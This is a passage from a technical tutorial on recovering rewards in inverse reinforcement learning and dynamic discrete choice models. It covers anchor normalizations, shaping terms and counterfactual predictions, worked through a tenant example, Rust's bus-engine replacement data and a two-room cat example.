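r(H,switch) = 0.632 − 0.5(2.264) = −0.5

The contrasts are −1.5 and −0.5, as they should be.

### A wrong anchor that fits the same choices

Now suppose the analyst reasons that nothing happens in a year when the tenant stays put, and sets the reward of staying to zero in both states. The equation for H is unchanged. The equation for L becomes V(L) = 0.5V(L) + 0.132, so V(L) drops from 2.264 to 0.264. The same steps as before now give

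r(L,switch) = −1.827 − 0.5(1.346) = −2.5

r(H,switch) = 0.632 − 0.5(0.264) = 0.5

The tenant dislikes the year of moving equally whichever flat she leaves, and she moves out of the expensive one for the sake of cheaper rent later. With the zero anchor, however, the contrasts are −2.5 for the cheap flat and +0.5 for the expensive one, as if she hated moving out of the first and enjoyed moving out of the second. This happens because the anchor leaves no benefit from cheap rent, so the reward of moving has to account for her choices.

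Both sets of rewards produce exactly the observed probabilities. To see why, subtract the wrong equation for V from the correct one. The log π terms cancel. If δ(s) is the true anchor reward minus the assumed one, the difference f between the two value functions satisfies

f(s) = δ(s) + βE[f(s′)|s,a₀]

Here δ is 1 in L and 0 in H, so f(L) = 1 + 0.5f(L) = 2 and f(H) = 0. The true reward is therefore the wrong reward plus the shaping term f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a] with f = (2, 0):

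| State | Action | Wrong reward | Shaping term | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Stay | 0 | 2 − 0.5(2) = 1 | 1 |
| L | Switch | −2.5 | 2 − 0.5(0) = 2 | −0.5 |
| H | Stay | 0 | 0 − 0.5(0) = 0 | 0 |
| H | Switch | 0.5 | 0 − 0.5(2) = −1 | −0.5 |

The function f is the discounted total of the anchor errors if she took the anchor action forever, so the same errors have a larger effect when she is more patient (β closer to 1). In this problem, an error of 1 in the reward of staying in L shifts each contrast by β/(1 − β), which is 1 at β = 0.5 and 19 at β = 0.95.

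Suppose a new law lets tenants carry their old rent to their next flat. Switching and staying then both leave the state unchanged, so the choice depends only on the reward contrast. The chance of switching in H is 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.378 under the true reward and 1/(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.622 under the wrong reward. She currently switches in 49 per cent of high-rent years, so the law would make moving less common under the true reward but more common under the wrong one.

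### Is an anchor only a normalization?

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. There is a good argument for this. For any r₀ and any policy that gives every action positive probability, the calculation in the proof produces a reward that generates that policy. Setting r₀ to zero therefore never worsens the fit, and no record of choices from the same environment can contradict it.

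The argument is about behaviour in the recorded environment, though, and the analyst wants reward contrasts. Giving one option a reward of zero is harmless in a single choice because the traveller never chooses between states, so the level of reward in each state doesn't matter. The tenant does choose between states, and part of her reason for moving is the extra reward from staying at the low rent rather than the high one. Anchoring at zero means assuming that this extra reward is zero. econirl therefore describes the anchor as an identifying assumption that the choices cannot prove. In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (2013, published in a journal in 2014), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki put "normalization" in quotation marks and show that it is harmless for some predictions but not for others.

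The anchor is partly a normalization. If the assumed anchor reward is wrong by the same amount c in every state, then f equals c/(1 − β) everywhere. Its expected value is the same after every action, so the contrasts are correct. If the analyst had set the reward of switching to zero instead of the reward of staying, the calculation would have returned 1.5 for staying in L and 0.5 for staying in H. Zero is also the wrong reward for switching, but it is 0.5 too high in both states, so every recovered reward would be 0.5 too high and the contrasts would still be correct, at −1.5 and −0.5.

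With |S| states, anchoring an action fixes |S| numbers. One of them, the overall level, is a free choice. The other |S| − 1 are claims about how the anchor's reward varies between states. An analyst who sets the anchor's reward to zero in every state therefore needs to argue that its true reward is about the same in all of them. That may be reasonable for an outside option such as not shopping, but it is much harder to defend for staying in a flat whose rent varies.

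An analyst can instead restrict the form of the reward. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) points out that such restrictions can also determine the reward, and that any that do are equivalent to stipulating the rewards of a reference action. Suppose the analyst assumes that staying in H is worth 0 and that a year of moving is worth the same at either rent, but leaves the reward x of staying in L unknown. Repeating the anchor calculation with r₀ = (x, 0) gives a reward for moving of −2.5 + 2x in L and 0.5 − x in H. These are equal only if x = 1, which makes both −0.5. This recovers the true rewards without assuming a value for x, but it requires the assumption that moving is worth the same at either rent.

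The same assumption gives a linear reward with two weights, one for staying in L and one for switching. Its contrast matrix is

X = [[−1, 1], [0, 1]]

which has full column rank. The correct contrasts give weights of 1 and −0.5. The wrong contrasts give 3 and 0.5, also uniquely. But a weight of 3 says that staying in L is worth 3, while the analyst computed those contrasts by assuming it was worth 0. When the anchor's own features are not all zero, comparing the fitted reward of the anchor with the assumed one can expose an error like this, which the rank of X cannot. The comparison only shows that the anchor and the linear form are incompatible. It does not show which of them is wrong.

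### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

The carried-rent law made the two rewards predict different choices, but some other changes do not. Two rewards that fit the same choices differ by a shaping term. After the environment or the rewards change, they still predict the same choices if and only if their difference is also a shaping term in the new problem.

Suppose the government pays tenants who move an amount worth 1 unit of reward. Adding 1 to the reward of switching in both the true and the wrong reward leaves their difference as it was, and the transitions have not changed, so both still imply the same behaviour. A subsidy that halves the cost of moving is different. Under the true reward it raises the reward of switching from −0.5 to −0.25 in both states. An analyst with the wrong reward would change −2.5 to −1.25 in L and 0.5 to 0.25 in H, so the subsidy would make moving out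 of the expensive flat less attractive. Solving the soft Bellman equation for each case gives these chances of switching:

| Change | L, true reward | L, wrong reward | H, true reward | H, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Payment of 1 for moving | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Halved cost of moving | 0.161 | 0.284 | 0.538 | 0.482 |
| Switching leaves the rent unchanged | 0.182 | 0.076 | 0.378 | 0.622 |

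Kalouptsidi and colleagues trace the general results behind this pattern. Aguirregabiria proved in 2010 that a known additive change in rewards gives a unique prediction in two-action problems with a finite horizon. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and, separately, Norets and Tang (2014) extended this to infinite horizons and showed that predictions under changed transitions are generally not unique. Norets and Tang also proved that the prediction is still unique when the change multiplies every reward by one common factor and then adds known amounts, because a multiple of a shaping term is still a shaping term. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, among changes in reward that are linear apart from an added constant, only known additions, a common scale factor and a common shift in level give a unique prediction whatever the transition probabilities are. Any other change, such as a percentage subsidy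 to one action, has to be checked case by case.

The check uses only the transitions. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P₀ for the anchor's matrix, and r_a for the vector of rewards of action a across states. Combining the equations of the anchor proof gives

r_a = A_a r₀ + log π_a − A_a log π₀, where A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP₀)⁻¹

The matrix A_a shows how the recovered reward of action a responds to what the analyst assumes about the anchor. For the tenant,

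A_switch = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

so assuming one unit less for staying in L lowers the recovered reward of switching by 2 in L and raises it by 1 in H. These are exactly the errors found above. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that when only the transitions change, the prediction is the same for every possible r₀ if and only if A_a is the same before and after for every action. Under the carried-rent law, A_switch becomes the identity matrix, so the condition fails. If the anchor's transitions stay the same, the formula for A_a shows that the condition holds only if no other action's transitions change either.

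Removing an option is safe if it does not alter the states or the transitions of the remaining actions, because the proof that shaping leaves the softmax policy unchanged holds for any set of actions. Adding an option is safe only in special cases, such as when its reward and transitions are the same weighted average of those of existing options. Otherwise the analyst has to state the new option's reward on the same scale as the existing rewards, and the choice data do not determine the levels on that scale.

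Predicting choices is also easier than measuring how much better off someone is. If every reward doubles, the true and wrong rewards imply the same choices for the tenant. But the gap between their value functions grows from f to 2f, so the gains they imply for her from the change in L differ by 2. With a known additive payment, the gap stays at f, and the two rewards imply the same gain as well as the same behaviour.

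Comparing the values of two policies needs no anchor if the transitions and discount factor are those under which the agent acted. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that every reward that fits the choices then gives the same difference in value. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the expected f at the starting state, so it cancels in the difference. Starting from L, staying forever is worth 2 to the tenant and switching every year is worth −1. With the wrong reward, the values are 0 and −3. The difference is 3 in both cases, and also when log π is used as the reward. An analyst can therefore estimate how much value an agent would lose or gain, relative to current behaviour, by reoptimising over a restricted menu.

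### Scrap values, land prices and farmland

Economists face this problem when they study firms entering and leaving markets. In the model of Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, an active firm pays a fixed cost each period, a new entrant also pays an entry cost, and a firm that leaves receives a scrap value, for instance from selling its land. Even when the analyst already knows the firm's variable profits, data on entry and exit determine only two combinations of these three quantities, not each one separately: the entry cost minus the scrap value, and the fixed cost plus the entry cost minus the discounted scrap value expected next period.

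The most common solution is to set the scrap value to zero, which amounts to using inactivity as a zero anchor. The estimated entry cost is then the true entry cost minus the scrap value, and the estimated fixed cost is the true fixed cost plus today's scrap value minus the discounted scrap value expected next period. Other studies set the fixed cost to zero, and their estimated entry cost then includes all the fixed costs the firm would expect to pay if it stayed active forever.

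To see how much this matters, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated two groups of markets that differ only in how land prices evolve, with land about ten per cent cheaper on average in one group. They then predicted how firms in the expensive markets would behave if land prices there followed the cheaper group's pattern. With the true costs, firms become less likely to enter or stay at any given current land price. They expect land to get cheaper, so potential entrants wait and incumbents sell before their land loses value. If the costs are instead estimated by assuming a zero scrap value, firms are predicted to become more likely to enter and stay at every land price. In the estimated model, the firm has no resale value to lose and its fixed cost rises more steeply with the price of land than the true one does, so an expected fall in land prices makes being in the market more attractive.

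Whether a zero scrap value is harmless therefore depends on the question being asked. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki discuss Collard-Wexler's study of the concrete industry, which considers a change in the volatility of demand. A zero scrap value does no harm there if demand doesn't affect the price a closing plant can get for its assets. They also discuss a study by Das and colleagues of exporters facing a 20 per cent devaluation. In that case, a zero scrap value is safe only if firms that stop exporting have no foreign assets to sell, because the devaluation would change what those assets are worth.

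Predictions about percentage subsidies can be wrong even when the transitions stay the same. In a simulated entry problem, Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that setting fixed costs to zero inflates the estimated entry costs and scrap values. A subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost then appears so generous that firms profit from entering and leaving repeatedly. Setting the scrap value to zero instead lowers the estimated entry cost, sometimes below zero, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can then have the wrong sign.

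Testing an anchor requires data beyond the choices themselves. Kalouptsidi and colleagues revisited Scott's model of American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. Scott lacked guidance on the size of some costs of switching between land uses, and so set them to zero. If farmland sells for what it is worth to its owners, resale prices directly measure the value function V. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues added these prices to the estimation, they rejected Scott's zeros. The original and corrected models predict the same long-run response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predict different responses, some in opposite directions, to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

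### Fixing an average instead of a single action

Sometimes the analyst has better information about the average reward across several actions than about any one of them. van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor to this case. The analyst chooses a reference policy ν, which gives each action a known probability ν(a|s), and supplies the average reward under it in each state:

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

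Anchoring an action is the special case in which ν puts all its probability on one action. The neural-network method Deep PQR uses this form. If ν gives every action equal probability and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero, which is another common convention.

The proof needs only one change. Averaging the earlier formula r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)|s,a] over ν and rearranging gives

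V(s) = g(s) − Σ_a ν(a|s) log π(a|s) + β Σ_a ν(a|s) E[V(s′)|s,a]

This is the anchor equation with each term averaged over the reference policy ν. It is again a contraction with one bounded solution, and substituting that solution for V in the formula for r gives the reward. The data must give usable probabilities for every action to which ν gives weight, but ν does not have to resemble the agent's behavior.

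With the correct g, every reference policy recovers the same true reward. For the tenant, an equal mix of staying and switching has an average reward of 0.25 in L and −0.25 in H, and supplying those two numbers gives contrasts of −1.5 and −0.5. With g set to zero, the answer depends on the reference policy:

| Reward set to zero in both states | Contrast in L | Contrast in H | Chance of switching in H if rent carries over |
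|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Average of staying and switching | −1.75 | −0.25 | 0.438 |
| Switching | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 |

In this example, the average does better than staying because it varies less between the two states, by 0.5 instead of 1. Spreading the reference over several actions does not make zero a safe value in general. The advantage of the wider class is that it can use more kinds of outside evidence. Van der Laan and colleagues note that if a separate dataset records rewards for actions drawn from ν, as a randomised trial might, the average recorded reward in each state can serve as g.

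## Rust's bus engines: which cost parameters the data can separate

Harold Zurcher managed bus maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Each month he decided, for every bus, whether to keep its engine or replace it. Like the tenant's choices, his decisions changed the state he faced next. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) uses these decisions to estimate how quickly maintenance gets more expensive as an engine ages and how costly a replacement is.

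Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, which supply 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 replacements. He had no records of monthly maintenance costs or breakdowns, so the cost he inferred combines fuel, insurance and repairs with Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down.

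Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. If only mileage mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine once it passed a fixed mileage. To account for the variation, Rust gave each action a monthly shock, such as a failed component or a full workshop. The shocks also make more parameters recoverable, because the choices then determine a probability of replacement at each mileage. Rust points out that under a fixed threshold the choices determine only the threshold, which is enough to recover at most one cost parameter.

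### The nested fixed-point estimator

Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles and first estimated how far the buses travel each month. In his group 4, made up of 37 buses from 1975, a bus stayed in the same interval in 39 per cent of months, moved up one in 60 per cent and moved up two in the rest.

He then estimated the costs with two nested loops. The outer loop sets a value of θ. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for that θ, and the softmax formula turns the solution into a probability for each decision Zurcher made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the choices. The outer loop adjusts θ until this likelihood stops rising. Finally, Rust maximised the joint likelihood of mileages and choices, which barely changed the estimates.

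The inner loop takes the most computation. Each substitution of a trial solution into the Bellman equation shrinks the error by only a factor of β, so at Rust's monthly β of 0.9999, halving the error could take about 6,900 substitutions. Rust instead used a version of Newton's method, which needed two iterations and about a minute on an IBM PC. The work in each Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, which is why Rawat and Rust call the method burdensome for large problems. Estimators based on conditional choice probabilities avoid solving the Bellman equation again for every θ.

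### Two mileages for two parameters

Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, in units of 5,000 miles. In the linear version of the model, keeping the engine costs θ₁x this month and replacing it costs RC. With θ = (θ₁, RC), keeping has features (−x, 0) and replacing has features (0, −1). Taking keeping as the reference action, the feature contrast is (x, −1) and the reward contrast is

Δr(x) = θ₁x − RC

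Every covered mileage adds one such row to X. Two different mileages m and n give

X = [[m, −1], [n, −1]]

with determinant n − m, which is not zero. Two distinct mileages are therefore enough for full column rank. The slope θ₁ is the change in the contrast per unit of mileage, and −RC is the contrast at zero mileage. EconIRL's *Bus engine replacement* (2026), a simulated version of the problem with 20 mileage intervals, reports the same result, a contrast rank of 2 out of 2.

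The analyst still needs an assumption to get the contrasts from the choices. Here it is that replacement costs the same at every mileage. The analyst doesn't need to know the cost, because an anchor reward that is wrong by the same amount in every state leaves the contrasts correct. Replacement also resets the mileage, so next month's state has the same distribution however worn the old engine was. The anchor equation then reduces to V(x) = K − log π(replace|x), where K is the same at every mileage. Substituting this into the formula for the log-odds gives

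Δr(x) = log[π(replace|x)/π(keep|x)] + β E[log π(replace|j) − log π(replace|x + j)]

where j is the number of intervals a bus moves up in a month. K has cancelled. At x = 0, the expectation is zero because keeping and replacing a new engine lead to the same future, so the log-odds of replacing a new engine equal −RC.

### Changing the model one piece at a time

Suppose we know the contrast at only one mileage, x = 40 (200,000 miles), where it equals −9.98. The null space of X then contains (1, 40), because raising the slope by 1 and the replacement cost by 40 leaves 40θ₁ − RC unchanged. A slope of 0 with a replacement cost of 9.98 therefore fits as well as a slope of 0.1 with a replacement cost of 13.98.

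Suppose we restore the other mileages and add a constant monthly cost, such as a garage fee, that the company pays whether or not it replaces the engine. Its feature is the same for both actions, so its column in X is zero. The cost doesn't affect choices through future rewards either, because it lowers the value of every plan equally. This is why Rust sets maintenance cost at zero mileage to zero. In his model, replacing an engine also incurs the maintenance cost of a new one, so any constant in the maintenance cost is part of the cost of both actions. He can still recover how much maintenance costs rise with mileage.

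A separate constant for each action creates a different problem. Add α₀ to the reward of keeping and α₁ to the reward of replacing. With weights (θ₁, RC, α₀, α₁), the row of X becomes

(x, −1, −1, 1)

The last three columns are multiples of one another, so the rank is still two however many mileages the data cover. The contrasts determine θ₁ and the combination RC + α₀ − α₁. If Zurcher's workshop inspects only the buses whose engines it keeps, at a cost of 0.5 each, then α₀ = −0.5, and a model that omits α₀ underestimates the replacement cost by 0.5.

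A quadratic maintenance cost, θ₁x + θ₂x², gives rows (x, x², −1), so separating θ₁, θ₂ and RC requires data at three distinct mileages. Suppose the data cover only 100,000 and 200,000 miles, or x = 1 and x = 2 in units of 100,000 miles. The polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2) = x² − 3x + 2 is zero at both, so adding (−3, 1, −2) to (θ₁, θ₂, RC) changes neither contrast. At 300,000 miles the polynomial equals 2, so the two sets of weights give different contrasts there.

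The same argument works for a polynomial cost of any degree d. A vector v is in the null space when the polynomial with coefficients v is zero at every covered mileage. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots, so d + 1 distinct covered mileages rule out every nonzero v. With d or fewer, there is always a nonzero v in the null space. The cubic cost that Rust also tried therefore needs four distinct mileages.

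### The scale of the shocks

So far, the shocks have had unit scale. Rawat and Rust write the soft Bellman equation for a general scale σ:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)/σ)

and the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Multiply r and σ by the same positive number k. Then kQ solves the new equation, since kQ/(kσ) = Q/σ and every term is k times what it was. The choice probabilities depend only on Q/σ, so they don't change. A manager with costs twice as high and shocks twice as large behaves exactly like the original one.

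Choices therefore identify only θ/σ, even when the contrast matrix has full column rank. The contrasts recovered with unit-scale formulas are already divided by σ, so the equation to solve is y = X(θ/σ). Rust fixes the variance of each shock at π²/6, which sets σ to one. He also fixes the means at zero, because a nonzero mean for the replacement shock would affect choices in the same way as α₁.

The ratio θ₁/RC doesn't depend on σ. An analyst who knows the dollar cost of a replacement can multiply it by this ratio to get the maintenance slope in dollars. Zurcher reported that in 1985 a replacement cost an average of $9,499 for groups 1 to 3 and $7,513 for group 4, including labour and parts.

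### Rust's estimates

The table gives Rust's estimates for the linear cost at β = 0.9999, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column is the ratio of the two estimates multiplied by the recorded replacement cost.

| Buses | Replacement cost RC | 1,000 × slope θ₁ | Extra monthly cost per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1–3 | 11.727 (2.602) | 4.826 (1.792) | $3.91 |
| Group 4 | 10.075 (1.582) | 2.293 (0.639) | $1.71 |
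| All four groups | 9.756 (1.227) | 2.628 (0.618) | $2.17 |

Rust's text gives $3.75 for groups 1 to 3, slightly less than his tabulated estimates imply, and $1.70 for group 4. The faster rise in costs explains why Zurcher replaced engines earlier in the newer buses even though replacing them cost about a quarter more. The slope also depends on the units of mileage. When Rust used 175 narrower mileage intervals, the slope for groups 1 to 3 fell by about half and RC stayed at 11.73.

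These small slopes matter mainly through their effect on future costs. For a group 4 engine with 450,000 miles, replacement saves about $154 in maintenance this month and costs $7,513, a reward contrast of about −9.9. That contrast alone would make replacement extremely rare, but Rust's fitted probability of replacement at that mileage is about 7 per cent, a log-odds of −2.6. The difference of about 7.3, or $5,400, is the discounted value of starting next month with a new engine instead of the old one.

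Zurcher's choices at low mileage give almost no direct information about RC. At the group 4 estimate, he would replace a brand-new engine about once in 24,000 months, but the group has only 4,292 bus-months of data. In Rust's four groups, no replacement happened before 121,300 miles, so observed frequencies give no finite log-odds at low mileages. Rust's estimator still gives a finite answer because the linear cost function relates low mileages to the high ones, where Zurcher did replace engines. Rust's standard errors also assume that the cost is linear.

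The softmax assumption has weaknesses too. Rust's model requires each month's shocks to be independent of the previous month's, given mileage. He tested this and found strong evidence against it for groups 1 to 3 but not for group 4. He suggests that lasting differences between individual buses may be the cause.

### Comparing cost functions

Rust also tried other forms of maintenance cost, including one with a free value for every mileage interval. The log-likelihoods below are for the choices in all four groups.

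| Maintenance cost | Weights besides RC | β = 0.9999 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Square root | 1 | −299.31 | −302.70 |
| Quadratic | 2 | −297.94 | −299.33 |
| Cubic | 3 | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Hyperbolic, θ₁/(91 − x) | 1 | −305.61 | −325.70 |
| Any function of mileage | 90 | −261.64 | −261.64 |

Rust tested each parametric form against the unrestricted one and could not reject any of them. The polynomial costs fit about equally well but give very different predictions for old engines. The probability of replacement falls after 350,000 miles with the quadratic and rises sharply after 300,000 with the cubic. The data cover far more than the four mileages a cubic needs, so the rank condition holds, but very few observations lie beyond 300,000 miles. Rust warned in advance that collinearity among the polynomial terms could make their weights imprecise.

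Rust chose the linear and square-root models based on an interview with Zurcher as well as the recorded decisions. Zurcher picked the curves from these two models as the best description of what he did. In both, the probability of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles. Zurcher explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage.

Estimation of another form, the power function θ₁x^θ₂, never converged. The search pushed θ₂ towards zero and θ₁ towards infinity, probably because the function is close to θ₁ + θ₁θ₂ log x at every mileage above zero when θ₂ is small. The first term is then almost a separate constant cost of keeping the engine, which can barely be distinguished from the replacement cost using the observed choices.

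The last column of the table assumes a manager who ignores the future (β = 0). With a linear cost, the forward-looking model fits clearly better, so Rust rejected short-sightedness. The advantage disappears with a cubic cost and is exactly zero when the cost can be any function of mileage. Rust notes that β is not identified without restrictions on the form of the cost. He could still argue that β = 0 is implausible, because for group 4 it implies that monthly costs rise by about $70 per 5,000 miles, instead of $1.71 in the forward-looking model.

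The test is also sensitive to small errors in the data. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall 2021) rebuilt the group 4 data from the original files and found that about ten bus-months belonged in a different mileage category. The estimates of θ₁ and RC matched Rust's, but the p-value for short-sightedness rose from 0.053 to 0.078. But the archive for a fuller version of the paper, which covers all 12 of Rust's estimates and six tests, describes the p-values as essentially unchanged.

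The choice of β affects forecasts. At the actual price of engine parts, both models predict the same number of replacements a year because both fit the same record. But Rust shows that demand responds much more strongly to price in the short-sighted model. The record contains almost no evidence about that response because the price had varied little.

### Replacement cost as an estimate or as an anchor

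Kang describes the same application differently, taking replacement as the anchor action and treating its payoff as part of the model's specification, not something to estimate. Rust did estimate that payoff, with a standard error, and used the company's cost records only afterwards to convert the results into dollars.

For the linear model, the two accounts are easy to reconcile. To make the anchor's reward zero, start from Rust's group 4 estimates and add 10.075 to the reward of both actions:

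| Version | Reward of keeping | Reward of replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | −0.0023x | −10.075 |
| Zero anchor | 10.075 − 0.0023x | 0 |

The added constant changes neither the contrasts nor the predicted choices. Rust assumes that maintaining a new engine costs nothing, which lets him recover the replacement cost. An analyst who uses the zero anchor instead assumes that replacing costs nothing and recovers the same number, but interprets it as the reward of keeping a new engine.

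An analyst who anchors on the true dollar payoff has to leave σ, the scale of the shocks, free. Setting the reward of replacement to −7,513 and the maintenance cost of a new engine to zero gives σ = 7,513/10.075, or about $746. Fixing σ at one as well would impose a restriction that choice data could contradict, unlike a zero anchor. For instance, a replacement reward of −5 with both of Rust's normalisations would imply that Zurcher replaces 0.7 per cent of brand-new engines every month.

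Both versions assume that replacement has the same reward at every mileage. Rust defines the replacement cost as the price of a new engine minus the scrap value of the old one, so the assumption fails if engines with more miles have a lower scrap value. Suppose each 5,000 miles lowers the scrap value by κ. The true contrast is then (θ₁ − κ)x − RC, but the anchor calculation gives {θ₁ − (1 − β)κ}x − RC. With κ = 0.01, about $7.50 for group 4, the true slope is −0.0077 and the recovered slope is 0.0023.

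The maintenance slope is correct to within 0.000001, even though the recovered contrasts are wrong. In Rust's model, replacing an engine doesn't affect how far the bus travels. Each mile therefore lowers the scrap value of whichever engine is in the bus by the same amount, and Zurcher's decisions change only when the company bears that loss, which hardly matters at β = 0.9999. If scrap value fell steeply at first and then levelled off, the effect would not cancel, because replacing engines more often would increase the total loss.

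## Rewards that depend only on the state

Rust's feature contrasts were informative because keeping and replacing a bus engine have different features. In many problems, however, the reward depends only on the state. A robot in a maze, for example, earns its reward for being at the goal, whichever way it turns next. Every action in a state then has the same features, so X = 0, and by the rank theorem the reward contrasts contain no information about θ. EconIRL warns that such features cannot explain differences in payoff between actions. Behaviour can still determine θ, because different actions lead to different states.

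### Learning a weight from where actions lead

Suppose a cat spends each hour in a cool hall (state L) or a warm kitchen (state H). At the end of the hour, it either stays or switches rooms. An hour in the kitchen is worth θ and an hour in the hall is worth 0, whether the cat then stays or switches. The cat's discount factor is β = 0.5.

From either room, one action leads to the kitchen and the other to the hall, so

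V(H) = θ + log{exp βV(H) + exp βV(L)}

V(L) = log{exp βV(H) + exp βV(L)}

The two logs are the same, so V(H) − V(L) = θ. The current hour's reward cancels when we compare two actions in the kitchen, which leaves

log π(stay|H) − log π(switch|H) = β{V(H) − V(L)} = βθ

With θ = 1, the log-odds are 0.5, so the cat stays in the kitchen with probability 0.622 and moves there from the hall with the same probability. An observer who knows β can divide the log-odds by 0.5 and recover θ = 1, even though the contrast matrix is zero.

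The observer needs no anchor action here, because assuming that the reward is the same for both actions already fixes every reward contrast at zero. The observer can then infer from the cat's choices how much more the kitchen is worth than the hall, but only if the cat cares about the future. At β = 0.05, the cat would stay in the kitchen with probability 0.512, and at β = 0 its choices would contain no information about θ. An observer who doesn't know β learns only the product βθ.

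If each room has its own weight, θ_L and θ_H, the same steps give log-odds of β(θ_H − θ_L). Adding the same number to both weights doesn't change the log-odds, so the direction (1, 1) is undetermined. As in the tenant's problem, the overall level of reward can't be recovered from behaviour. For example, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 100 and 101.

### The dynamic contrast matrix

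To generalise, we need a matrix that includes the future features an action leads to. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the value V(s) equals Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) for every action. Averaging over the actions with the observed probabilities gives

V = Φ_πθ + h + βP_πV

Row s of Φ_π contains the average features in state s under the policy, h(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy there, and P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. Solving for V gives

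V = (I − βP_π)⁻¹(Φ_πθ + h)

The inverse (I − βP_π)⁻¹ equals I + βP_π + β²P_π² + …, so multiplying by it sums discounted future amounts. The expected discounted total of each feature is M = (I − βP_π)⁻¹Φ_π, and that of entropy is η = (I − βP_π)⁻¹h, which gives V = Mθ + η. As with the anchor equation, using the observed policy makes this equation linear in θ.

Now define the dynamic features of an action as its immediate features plus the discounted total that follows:

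z(s,a) = φ(s,a) + βE[M(s′)|s,a]

Substituting V into the log-odds gives

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) − β{E[η(s′)|s,a] − E[η(s′)|s,a₀]} = {z(s,a) − z(s,a₀)}ᵀθ

The analyst can calculate everything on the left. Stacking these numbers into a vector w, and the differences in dynamic features into the dynamic contrast matrix Z, gives

w = Zθ

The equation w = Zθ has the same form as y = Xθ, so θ is unique if and only if Z has full column rank. We can compute w directly from the choices, the transitions and β, without the anchor or other assumption about rewards that y required, so the linear form of the reward is the only assumption about preferences.

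For the cat, M is the expected discounted number of hours in the kitchen, which is 0.62 starting from the hall and 1.62 starting from the kitchen. With staying as the reference action, the entries of Z are 0.5 in L and −0.5 in H. The entropy cancels because it is the same in both rooms, so the equations are 0.5 = 0.5θ and −0.5 = −0.5θ.

The tenant's rewards provide a less symmetric check. Her reward had one weight for staying at the low rent and one for switching flats, and the choice probabilities from before give

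Z = [[−1.543, 1.227], [0.543, 0.773]] and w = (−2.157, 0.157)

The solution is θ = (1, −0.5), her true weights. As before, the linear form restricts the reward enough that no anchor is needed.

### What the null space of Z contains

**Theorem.** Suppose the data cover every state and action. Then Zv = 0 if and only if φ(s,a)ᵀv is a shaping term.

**Proof.** Treat φ(s,a)ᵀv as a reward and let f = Mv, its expected discounted total under the observed policy. By the definition of z,

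z(s,a)ᵀv = φ(s,a)ᵀv + βE[f(s′)|s,a]

If Zv = 0, this quantity is the same for every action in a state. Its average over the policy is f(s), so it equals f(s) for each action. Rearranging gives φ(s,a)ᵀv = f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a], which is a shaping term.

Conversely, suppose φ(s,a)ᵀv = f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a] for some function f. Averaging over the policy gives f = Φ_πv + βP_πf, so f = Mv. Then z(s,a)ᵀv = f(s) for every action, so Zv = 0.

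So the weights are unique exactly when no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term. The entries of Z depend on the observed policy, but the null space of Z depends only on the features, the transitions and β. An analyst who knows these can therefore check whether the weights are identifiable before collecting any choice data.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a similar result for finite-horizon problems with general state spaces. It shows that shaping terms are exactly the rewards for which every action has zero advantage under every policy. When coverage is incomplete, the ambiguity is larger because rewards can also change freely wherever the expert never goes.

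### When X and Z have the same null space

Either rank condition can hold without the other. In the cat's problem, X is zero but Z determines the weight on being in the kitchen. The opposite happens when the feature is the shaping term with f(L) = 0 and f(H) = 1. Its values are 0 for staying in L, −0.5 for switching from L, 0.5 for staying in H and 1 for switching from H. The feature contrasts are −0.5 and 0.5, so X has full column rank, but the cat behaves the same way whatever the weight.

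| Features in the two-room problem | Number of weights | Rank of X | Rank of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Being in the hall, being in the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The shaping term above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switching rooms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the features of staying are zero in both states, and the ranks agree. This is true in general.

**Theorem.** If the anchor's features are zero in every state and coverage is full, X and Z have the same null space.

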